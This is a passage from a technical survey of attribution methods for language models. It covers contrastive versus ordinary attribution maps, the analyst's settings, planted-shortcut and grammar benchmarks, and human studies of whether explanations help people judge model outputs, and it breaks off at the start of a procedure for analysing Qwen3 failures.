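Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable, and Polyjuice's steady edits call for similar caution. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, warn that a map can be stable while crediting passages that merely repeat others. Their method, RISE, gives each passage of a prompt a share of credit according to

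I(passage; output | all other passages)

which is the information that the passage provides about the output beyond what the others already provide. A repeated instruction thus earns nothing extra. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of all the original passages unchanged, but their own formula contradicts this. If someone copies the one instruction that determined the output, each copy makes the other redundant and both score zero. RISE therefore has the same blind spot as erasure with "dreadful" and "awful".

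### The analyst's own settings

A map can also change when the model and the text stay exactly the same, because the person who makes it has chosen different settings. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, which Giang Nguyen of Guide Labs published in May 2026, argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until one has specified five things:

- The score is the number to attribute, such as a logit or a log-probability.
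- The conditioning is whatever stays at its actual value and receives no credit.
- The output is what one wants to explain, such as one token or a whole answer.
- The process is how the model generates text, for example one token at a time or by filling in masks over several rounds.
- The eligible features are the tokens that can receive credit.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". To explain "noir", one can let all the earlier tokens receive credit, including the French words the model has just written. Most of the credit then goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If one holds those words fixed and lets only the prompt receive credit, "black" receives the most. Both attributions are correct, but they measure different things.

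Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure which tokens received the attribution when OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, gave short answers to 120 factual questions. On average, 29% went to tokens the model had generated itself, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains general instructions. The other 36% went to markers of the chat format, especially the one at the beginning of the text, which tends to receive attention even though it carries no content.

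Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to read such a map as an explanation from the prompt. Imagine that a summary contains an invented fact, and the map for that fact highlights the preceding words of the summary but hardly anything in the source document. A developer might conclude that the document played no part. But the map shows only what helped to predict the next token from everything before it. A passage in the document may have shaped the earlier words of the summary, or may look unimportant only because those words received credit too. To find out what in the document mattered, the developer would have to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and give credit only to the document. (CAGE answers yet another question, because it includes influence through those words.)

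Holding the generated words fixed removes their scores from the map. It also changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline, because those words stay intact along the way. As a result, the ranking of the prompt tokens relative to one another also changed, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the two maps.

Merely changing the score had a similar effect. For the same token in the same answer, Nguyen compared maps of its logit, log-probability and probability:

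| Maps compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, because a token's probability always rises and falls with its log-probability. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so plain gradients would rank the input tokens identically for both scores. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and multiplying by the probability gives almost no weight to points where the token is still very unlikely. The two maps therefore emphasize different parts of the path, most of which runs through embeddings that correspond to no real text. The disagreement reflects the use of Integrated Gradients at least as much as the choice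 of score.

Some of it may also be numerical error, since OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and the experts it uses can change abruptly along the path. Such a jump changes the output but adds nothing to the average slope. For example, if f is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, the average slope along the path is 0, and Integrated Gradients misses the entire change.

Nguyen measured the completeness error on 60 of the questions, meaning the gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should add up to, as a share of that change. The median error was 56% with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding points did not reliably help. When Nguyen kept the experts fixed to those the model had used on the real input, the error fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. But this also changes what the map explains, because the model would have used other experts away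 from the real input. On Steerling-8B, which does not switch between experts along the path, the error mostly shrank as the number of points grew.

The rankings were still somewhat useful despite poor completeness. Deleting tokens in the order of their scores worked better than random deletion for 91% of the generated tokens, and putting tokens back in that order beat random insertion for 78%. The completeness error correlated only weakly with success on these tests, at −0.26 and −0.22. Integrated Gradients did much worse in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test with an editor, but Nguyen's task is probably easier. The next token often depends heavily on the few tokens just before it, so a method can beat a random order by finding those. Win rates also don't measure the size of the advantage.

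### Does naming a foil make maps more stable?

When an explanation uses a foil, contrasting logits gives the same map as contrasting log-probabilities, so the disagreement behind the 0.57 in Nguyen's table disappears. A difference between probabilities would still give another map. The foil is also a new setting to choose, although similar foils can give similar maps.

The other four settings still have to be chosen, but a foil can make a bad choice less misleading. "Le chien est" makes both "noir" and "blanc" likely, so its credit should mostly cancel when the two are contrasted. "Black" in the prompt should then rank first, even if the French words can still receive credit. With the feminine form "noire" as the foil, the masculine noun "chien" should rank first instead. That ranking would also be correct, but it could still mislead a reader who wanted an explanation from the prompt.

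No published study appears to compare how stable contrastive and ordinary maps of text models are when the seed or wording changes. Yin and Neubig evaluated their contrastive maps against known grammatical evidence and with human users, and grouped foils by the similarity of their maps, but did not test stability.

Many of the existing tests used film reviews with two labels. Eberle and colleagues found that ordinary and contrastive LRP maps were almost identical for such reviews, so naming "positive" as the foil for a negative review would probably have made little difference to the tests' results.

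For language models, the outcome depends on whether the two maps change together. Suppose retraining shifts a token's score for "barking" by a typical amount s and its score for "crying" by the same typical amount. If ρ is the correlation between the shifts, the typical shift in the contrastive score is

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose retraining a model shifts a token's attribution scores for two output words, each with standard deviation s, and the two shifts have correlation ρ. The contrastive score, which is the difference between the two scores, then shifts with a standard deviation of 1.41s if the shifts are uncorrelated and 0.45s if ρ is 0.9. The contrast reduces the shift only if ρ is above 0.5. Even a smaller shift may be enough to reorder the tokens, because contrastive scores are often smaller to begin with. Researchers could measure ρ by retraining a language model with several seeds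 and comparing its attribution maps for pairs of words.

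## Tests against evidence known in advance

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) apply four common attribution methods to the same BERT classifier and the same short film review. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient norm, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in the review couldn't tell from these results whether it did. One way to choose between methods is to test them on cases where researchers already know which word decided the output, and check whether each method ranks that word first.

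### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues made sure of the answer by planting it. They used single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They copied some of the texts, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and set the label by one of three rules:

- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
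- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the second and third rules, the researchers inserted single special tokens into the ordinary texts so that one token alone would not indicate the label. They then trained BERT and a BiLSTM on the combined data.

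Two checks showed that the models relied on the planted tokens. The models chose the right label for at least 99.7% of new texts that contained the shortcut. Models trained only on the original data were right on 50% of these texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly fell.

The table gives the results for the single sentences. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top, where the top is one token for the first rule and two for the others.

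| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | BiLSTM: single | BiLSTM: context | BiLSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

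The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the BiLSTM it typically found only one of two planted tokens. Gradient times input did badly on BERT, though it did well on the BiLSTM. A method could also succeed on an easy shortcut and fail on a harder one. On the BiLSTM, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time in all three datasets, but its precision was only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in full film reviews.

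For BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline matched gradient times input to two decimals on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, with either 100 or 1,000 points. This is probably because BERT rescales every embedding to a standard size before using it. Shrinking all the embeddings towards zero then changes nothing until they reach zero, and the gradients along the path differ only by a common factor, so averaging them can't change the ranking. Using mask tokens as the baseline raised precision on single tokens in full reviews from 0.59 to 0.99, so the zero baseline, rather than Integrated Gradients itself, accounts for much of the poor result.

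These tests cover only reliance on one or two words that completely determine the label. In the ordered-pair test, a map can score perfectly by highlighting both tokens without showing that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues tested only ordinary maps, not contrastive ones, though with two labels a foil would probably have changed little.

### The grammar experiment

For language models, Yin and Neubig took their known evidence from grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. The text of their paper mentions 12 sets, but its tables list 11, as do Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, who later reran the test on more models. The sets cover five kinds of grammatical choice:

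| Sentence so far | Target | Foil | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help | herself | himself | Katherine |
| Amanda was respected by some | waitresses | picture | respected |
| Phillip was lifting this | mouse | mice | this |
| Even these trucks have | often | ever | Even |
| A sketch of lights | doesn't | don't | sketch |

Yin and Neubig wrote a rule for each kind, which software used to mark the deciding word. For verbs, for example, a parser finds the subject. They then computed ordinary and contrastive maps for GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. They compared the maps with the marked words in three ways:

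- The dot product adds up the scores of the marked words.
- Probes needed is the number of other tokens that rank above the first marked word, so lower is better.
- Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the first marked word.

If the marked word ranks first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Random scores can do as well when sentences are short. If one token is marked, a random order averages 0.75 with two tokens to rank and about 0.29 with ten.

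Averaged over the 11 sets, the mean reciprocal ranks in the paper's appendix come to:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

On average, the contrastive maps did better than the ordinary maps for every method and both models, though by only 0.01 to 0.12. The ordinary maps were barely distinguishable from random scores. Across the 66 combinations of set, method and model, contrastive maps beat random scores in 44 and ordinary maps did so in 31.

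The averages combine very different results. In the set where the pronoun's gender has to match a name, naming the foil raised GPT-2's score with gradient times input from 0.468 to 0.791. In the set with a determiner such as "this" directly before the noun, it lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.603. The ordinary map probably scored so high there because such maps tend to favour the token just before the gap, which in this set is the right answer. When an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, as in "those lucky guys", the ordinary score falls to 0.354, below the 0.406 for random scores, while the contrastive map gets 0.482.

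For most methods in the paper, the gain from naming a foil grew with the distance between the marked word and the target. Yin and Neubig infer that contrastive maps are better at capturing decisions that depend on more distant words. They may be right, but ordinary maps also get undeserved credit when the distance is one token, which would produce some of the same pattern. The average distances ranged only from one token to about four.

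Some of the sets hardly test anything. In the set that includes "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the subject is the only word before the verb, so any map would rank it first. Random scores average 0.85 on that set.

The three measures can also disagree. In the pronoun set where gradient times input improved so much, its dot product fell from 0.078 to −0.019. A marked word can rank near the top even though its average score is slightly negative. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the dot product is also biased towards the gradient norm, whose scores are never negative.

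### What separates the target from groups of foils

Yin and Neubig also used the maps to find evidence that nobody had marked. They grouped each target's foils by how similar their contrastive maps were, expecting linguistically similar foils to fall in the same group, as the female pronouns did for "he".

Some such grouping is expected, because a foil affects a gradient-based map only through its column in the unembedding matrix, so foils with similar columns get similar maps. GPT-2 uses the same weights for its input embeddings, and Yin and Neubig compared each group with the nearest neighbours of its most frequent foil among those embeddings. The neighbours of "she" included "he", "they" and "we", while the group contained only female forms. The groups therefore do not simply reproduce embedding similarity.

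The maps also suggest what GPT-2 relied on for each choice. A woman's name such as "Veronica" favoured "girl" over men's names, and words such as "age" favoured numbers over other words. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the map often pointed to a gender-neutral name, or to names and pronouns of the other gender. These are plausible hypotheses about the model, but no independent test confirmed them. Some groups also reveal little about language, such as those shown for "back" and "five", which consist mostly of very common words like "the", "to" and "and".

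### Natural sentences and newer models

BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes that they often vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, by Leila Arras and colleagues, instead uses about 28,600 natural sentences from Wikipedia. Each has at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, like "lights" in "a sketch of lights", so a map that simply favours nearby nouns would fail.

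Every map explained the model's choice of one verb form over the other, such as "is" over "are". The table gives the subject's mean reciprocal rank for the larger model tested from each family.

| Method | BERT-large | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
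| Gradient times input | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit, which adds up what each token contributes to the logits through attention at every layer. It performed best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP performed best on Llama. The gradient norm was competitive on BERT, as in the planted-shortcut tests, but slightly worse than random on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much.

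Every map in the study was contrastive, as in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test with an editor, so it can't show whether naming a foil helps. Gradient times input again did poorly even with a foil, scoring only a little better than random on GPT-2 and Llama. It did worse in Ferrando and colleagues' test on sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". On GPT-2 XL, contrastive gradient times input scored 0.13 for finding the earlier "Evelyn", compared with 0.24 for random scores and 0.83 for the contrastive gradient norm.

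The answer key can be wrong. In a similar test of verbs, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different one. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Is the marked word the right answer?

The grammar tests suit contrastive maps because grammatical rules identify the evidence for the specific contrast being explained. "Katherine" decides between "herself" and "himself", but "help" is part of the reason a pronoun comes next at all. An ordinary map of "herself" that ranked "help" first could be accurate and still score lower on these tests. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* concludes more generally that a test has to match the question an attribution answers.

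The advantage of contrastive maps in Yin and Neubig's experiment therefore comes partly from the experiment's design, and it isn't evidence that a foil makes a method more faithful. But the result was not guaranteed, since unrelated errors in the two maps could have obscured the deciding word. The experiment gives some reason to use a contrastive map for a contrastive question, at least with these methods.

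A second problem with both kinds of map is that the rules mark the word that determines which form is grammatical, but the model might use a different one. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the word "A" also indicates a singular subject. If GPT-2 relied on "A", a faithful map would rank it first and get a lower score. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the verb sets because many of the sentences had a word such as "many" or "most" before the subject. In Arras and colleagues' study, no method put more than 41% of its positive scores on the subject, on average. That could mean that the maps are noisy or that the models use other words as well, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

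Arras and colleagues scored only sentences for which the model chose the correct verb, but a model can be right without using the marked evidence. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens when a model translates English into French. The model has to translate "it" or "they" with a masculine or feminine pronoun, and people had marked the context words that settle the choice. The best model chose correctly in 83% of one set of film and television subtitles, but it needed the preceding context in only 58%. In the remaining 25%, it also chose correctly without that context, perhaps because it defaults to the masculine. For those sentences, a map that ignored the marked words might well be faithful.

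Running the model with and without the evidence, as Sarti and colleagues did, identifies the sentences where the evidence matters. It can also reveal influences that nobody would have thought to mark. In one of their examples, a model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence mentioned a kick-off at 10:00.

A newer test, in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), puts a plausible but irrelevant passage before one that contains the answer to a question, and checks which passage gets more credit. However, the model may have already learned the answer in training. The relevant passage also always comes second, so a method that favours later tokens would score well.

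Planted shortcuts largely avoid the problem, because researchers can verify that the model depends on the planted tokens. Researchers could combine the two designs by training a language model on texts with two planted tokens. One token would determine whether a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, and the other whether that verb is "barking" or "crying". An ordinary map of "barking" should highlight both tokens, while a contrastive map with "crying" as the foil should highlight only the second.

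## Studies with human readers and annotators

An attribution map can rank the right word first and still not help the person reading it. Researchers have tested whether naming a foil helps readers by asking people to predict a model's output from its maps, comparing the maps with words that people mark as reasons, and measuring whether contrastive explanations lead to better decisions.

### Predicting GPT-2's next word

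Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred as the next word of a text. They used 20 pairs of words, ten from BLiMP, such as "herself" and "himself", and ten that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "son" and "brother". Each student worked through ten pairs, with 40 sentences in a row for each, which gave 4,000 judgements. The students saw either no explanation or a map from one of four methods, and said after each guess whether the map had been useful. GPT-2 had preferred the true next word in half of the sentences, so a student could not do well by always choosing the word that fitted best.

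| Explanation | All guesses correct | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The percentages are consistent with 800 judgements per row. Naming a foil therefore added 13 correct guesses out of 800 with gradient times input and 12 with erasure. The average difference between contrastive and ordinary maps is 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points that the difference would have if all the judgements were independent.

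Each student made hundreds of judgements, and some word pairs were harder than others, so the judgements were not independent. Yin and Neubig therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the explanation method after accounting for differences between students and word pairs. The estimated effect on accuracy was 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. Yin and Neubig describe the gain as significant for both methods.

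Other rows of the same analysis make this hard to accept. When GPT-2 was right, the estimated effect was +2.6 points, although the students did 0.6 points worse on average with contrastive maps than with ordinary ones. When GPT-2 was wrong, the estimate was −1.0, although they did 3.8 points better with contrastive maps. The paper doesn't explain how the analysis coded the five conditions, so the estimates may not compare contrastive with ordinary maps. If they do, adjusting for students and word pairs must have reversed both signs, and a result that depends so heavily on the adjustment is fragile.

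Students' accuracy on GPT-2's mistakes was close to 50%, but they weren't quite guessing blindly. Without an explanation, they chose the true next word 74.5% of the time when GPT-2 was right. Had they done so equally often when GPT-2 was wrong, they would have predicted only 25.5% of its mistakes. They predicted 48.3%, probably because sentences that mislead GPT-2 are often ambiguous to people too. The maps added little. Contrastive erasure did 5 points better than ordinary erasure on the mistakes, but that is only 20 guesses out of 400.

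The clearest effect was on whether the students found the maps useful. With erasure, naming a foil raised the share of maps they found useful by 18 points and their accuracy by 1.5 points. They were more accurate when they found a map useful, but this doesn't show that the map helped, since an easy sentence could lead to both a correct guess and a favourable rating.

Like the grammar tests, the task favoured contrastive maps because it was a choice between a target and a foil. Given that advantage, a gain of 1.6 points is surprisingly small.

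Feedback on the students' guesses may also have narrowed all the gaps. The paper's sample screen shows a message that the guess was correct. If students got such feedback after every sentence, they could have learned GPT-2's tendencies with a pair of words over 40 sentences, even without a map.

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers train a second model to stand in for the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one copy of the stand-in with explanations and another without, then measures the difference in how well they predict the original model's outputs. This allows far more than 4,000 judgements, but a trained model can pick up regularities in the scores that no person would notice, so explanations that help the stand-in may not help people.

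The size of the highlighted unit may matter more than the foil. For question answering about a passage, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned attributions into English sentences and tested how much they helped to predict a model's answers to altered questions. Attributions to single tokens, the only kind in Yin and Neubig's maps, helped much less than attributions to whole sentences, even when the explanation included more tokens.

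### What annotators mark when they have a foil

Miller claims in his survey that people explain by contrast even when nobody names a foil. If so, the words they mark as reasons should resemble contrastive maps more than ordinary ones. Eberle and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this. They used four classification datasets, nine models and three attribution methods, and collected new human rationales for 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Some annotators marked the words that answered "why is this person described as a surgeon?" Others answered the same question with a foil added, such as "rather than a physician". Three annotators answered each version of the question for each biography.

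Annotators marked about 4 words per biography when given a foil, compared with 8 without one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" as reasons without a foil, but not when the foil was "physician". The theory of contrastive explanation predicts that they would leave out "medical degree", since physicians also have medical degrees.

Eberle and colleagues then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical choices and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between contrastive and ordinary rationales ranged from 0.40 to 0.73, depending on the occupation. Annotators who answered the same version of the question agreed with each other about as much. Agreement was highest for dentists, whose biographies contain obvious keywords, and lowest for physicians. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

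The kappa scores are compatible with a real effect of the foil, so that conclusion needs some care. Suppose a biography has 60 words, the ordinary rationale has 8 of them, and the contrastive rationale is the best 4 of those 8. Kappa would then be about 0.63, well within the observed range. The foil may therefore have made annotators drop half of their reasons without adding new ones, but ordinary disagreement between annotators could produce the same kappa.

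The instructions also made the two versions more alike. Annotators without a foil knew that everyone in the biographies had one of five medical occupations and were told to avoid generic words, so they may well have had the other four occupations in mind as foils. Annotators with a foil were told to leave out words that fitted it, which could account for much of the difference in length. They had also passed a pilot round that excluded people whose choices agreed poorly with those of others, while the other group had no such test. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a foil when told how to use it, but is much weaker evidence of whether they supply one themselves.

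Eberle and colleagues also compared the human rationales with the models' LRP maps, and this result was clearer. For each biography, they took as many top-scoring words from the map as the annotators had marked. Contrastive maps agreed with human rationales about as well as ordinary maps did, with differences of at most 0.06, whichever version of the question the annotators had answered. For film reviews with two labels, where a foil adds almost nothing to the map, both kinds of map had a kappa of 0.46 with human rationales.

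Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and the study contains an example of how it can mislead. No human rationale included a gendered word, but the models' maps often gave such words high scores, especially GPT-2's. In the data, 91% of nurses are women and 85% of surgeons are men. Eberle and colleagues suggest that this reliance on gendered words may be one reason GPT-2's maps agreed less with people. If GPT-2 did use "she" to recognize nurses, the maps that showed this were the most useful ones for checking the model for bias, even though it lowered their agreement with annotators.

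### When a foil should matter

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether contrast is useful, but the test conditions differed. Yin and Neubig used a language model that chooses from a whole vocabulary, focused on easily confused words, and made sure the model was wrong half the time. Eberle and colleagues used classifiers with at most eight labels, and most of the classifiers were right about nine times in ten. A foil may matter more when many outputs compete and the model is unsure, which would explain the different results.

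The evidence for the claim about uncertainty is fairly direct. For RoBERTa's LRP maps, the model's certainty correlated with the similarity between its contrastive and ordinary maps (0.60 to 0.73).

The part about many competing outputs has weaker support. T5, the only one of the three models that generates its answer as text, had the least similar maps on the biographies. But it also differs from the other two in architecture and training, so its vocabulary size may not be the cause. Going from five occupations to eight classes of animal did not consistently make the two kinds of map less alike. With eight classes, the correlations were 0.54 to 0.79 for T5 and 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2, and RoBERTa's were higher than with five.

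A contrastive map can differ from an ordinary one without being more helpful. For the middle-sized T5, the correlation between the two kinds of map was only 0.48, yet naming the foil hardly changed how well the maps agreed with people. The correlation covers every token in the biography, while the comparison with people covers only the few highest-scoring ones, so much of the difference may lie among words that no reader would look at.

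The claim that people benefit more from a foil when more outputs compete is therefore conjecture. Testing it would require one model and one group of readers, and questions that vary in the number of plausible outputs and the model's confidence. No published study appears to have done this. Yin and Neubig's experiment gives reason not to expect a large effect, since it found only a small gain under conditions about as favourable to contrast as one could arrange.

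### Contrasts put into words

An explanation can also state the contrast in a sentence. Paranjape and colleagues wrote templates like "P is ___ while Q is ___" for commonsense questions with two possible answers, such as whether someone who wanted a sweeter snack ate the peanuts or the raisins. A language model filled in the gaps to give, for example, "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". A second model, GPT-2 XL, then picked an answer based on the question and several such sentences. Its accuracy rose without further training, from 54.8% to as much as 60.3% on one question set and from 62.6% to 73.4% on another.

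Crowd workers compared these sentences with the output of self-talk, an earlier method in which a model generates general questions like "what are the properties of a menudo?" and answers them.

| Share of explanations rated | Self-talk, first set | Contrastive, first set | Self-talk, second set | Contrastive, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 70.4% | 73.1% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Factually correct | 40.8% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 39.4% |
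| Helpful | 22.5% | 42.8% | 27.7% | 32.8% |

The contrastive sentences scored higher than self-talk in every row, and nearly twice as high on helpfulness for the first set. But the sample favoured them, because the raters saw only questions that the contrastive system had answered correctly and that GPT-2 XL had got wrong without an explanation. Self-talk is also a weak stand-in for an ordinary explanation, because its questions may not concern the choice between the answers. Even in this favourable sample, most of the contrastive sentences were not factually correct.

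Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether the model used the contrast. They swapped the two answers in each sentence, so that raisins became salty and peanuts sweet. If people accepted the swapped sentence as true, they found the other answer more likely in 67% of cases for the first question set and 59% for the second. The model's accuracy fell by only 3% to 8%. The model evidently used the contrast to some extent, but most of its answers did not depend on it, so a reader who took the sentence as the model's reason would often be wrong.

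### Do contrastive explanations improve decisions?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations make people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers are correct or incorrect. It also reports that showing sources increases reliance on correct answers and reduces it on incorrect ones.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tried to correct this by giving people both sides. Eighty crowd workers judged 20 claims each. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with its reasons, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, or both the passages and the verdict. The table splits their accuracy by whether ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was correct.

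| What people saw | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but also reduced the benefit when ChatGPT was right. On these figures, the two-sided version would give better results overall only if the model were right less than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The two-sided version was also no better than the passages, although reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

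Some of the effect may not come from contrast. Only the one-sided explanations included ChatGPT's verdict, so people in the two-sided group had no verdict to follow. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to argue for the false side, and people took this as a sign of which side was true. A model that could argue convincingly for either side would remove that clue.

In a newer experiment, people did see the answer along with the two sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave groups of 25 high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong.

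| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

People who saw the two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, and still accepted more correct ones than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this condition really improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers. But people who saw the full reasoning had the same overall accuracy, and a fifth group, who saw a summary of the reasoning, also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people with no explanation. With about 200 judgements per group, the two-sided arguments' 2-point lead over one-sided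 ones in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons. Judging by the earlier figures, testing with a model that is wrong half the time also favours two-sided explanations. People still preferred the one-sided arguments, rating them helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided ones.

In both experiments, the "contrastive" explanations added the case against the answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations closer to the question "why P rather than Q?" in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, a retired woman who wants more muscle and flexibility, the AI recommended pilates. The contrastive explanation said that many people would choose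 resistance training, and that pilates does more for flexibility although resistance training builds more muscle. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates.

Of these decision studies, this one also comes closest to contrastive attribution. Its recommendations came from a linear formula that scored each exercise on intensity, goals and preferences. To explain a recommendation, the system subtracted the foil's score on each factor from the recommended exercise's and reported only the differences, which GPT-4 turned into prose.

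Participants first made five choices alone, then 14 with help, then another five alone. The table shows their accuracy in the last two parts, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

| Help in the middle part | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 57% | 43% |

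People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02), but they were no more accurate while they had the AI's help. Both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations. The contrast was unlikely to reduce this number, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too and usually less tempting, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer. The learning gain was larger for people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking.

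The choice of foil seemed to matter, though less clearly. Accuracy afterwards was 41% with a randomly chosen foil, but the difference from accuracy with the predicted foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a reasonable option. They expect contrastive explanations to be most valuable when there are many options, because the foil is then less obvious. That fits the conjecture about competing outputs, but they didn't vary the number of options.

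Their predicted foil came from a model of what people choose before seeing the AI's recommendation. Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment suggests that this may not be the best guide, because the outcome itself changes which alternative people have in mind. In one scenario, Frank wants a hot room to be cooler, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Beforehand, one might expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. A system might therefore guess the foil better by predicting what would surprise users about the recommendation rather than what they would have chosen without it.

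## Contrastive attribution applied to real model failures

A developer investigating a mistake usually knows what the model should have written, so the right answer can serve as the foil. Tan and colleagues tried this on 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks, to test whether contrastive attribution works outside the short, hand-built prompts of earlier studies.

### From a failure to a pair of tokens

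Their procedure has five steps:

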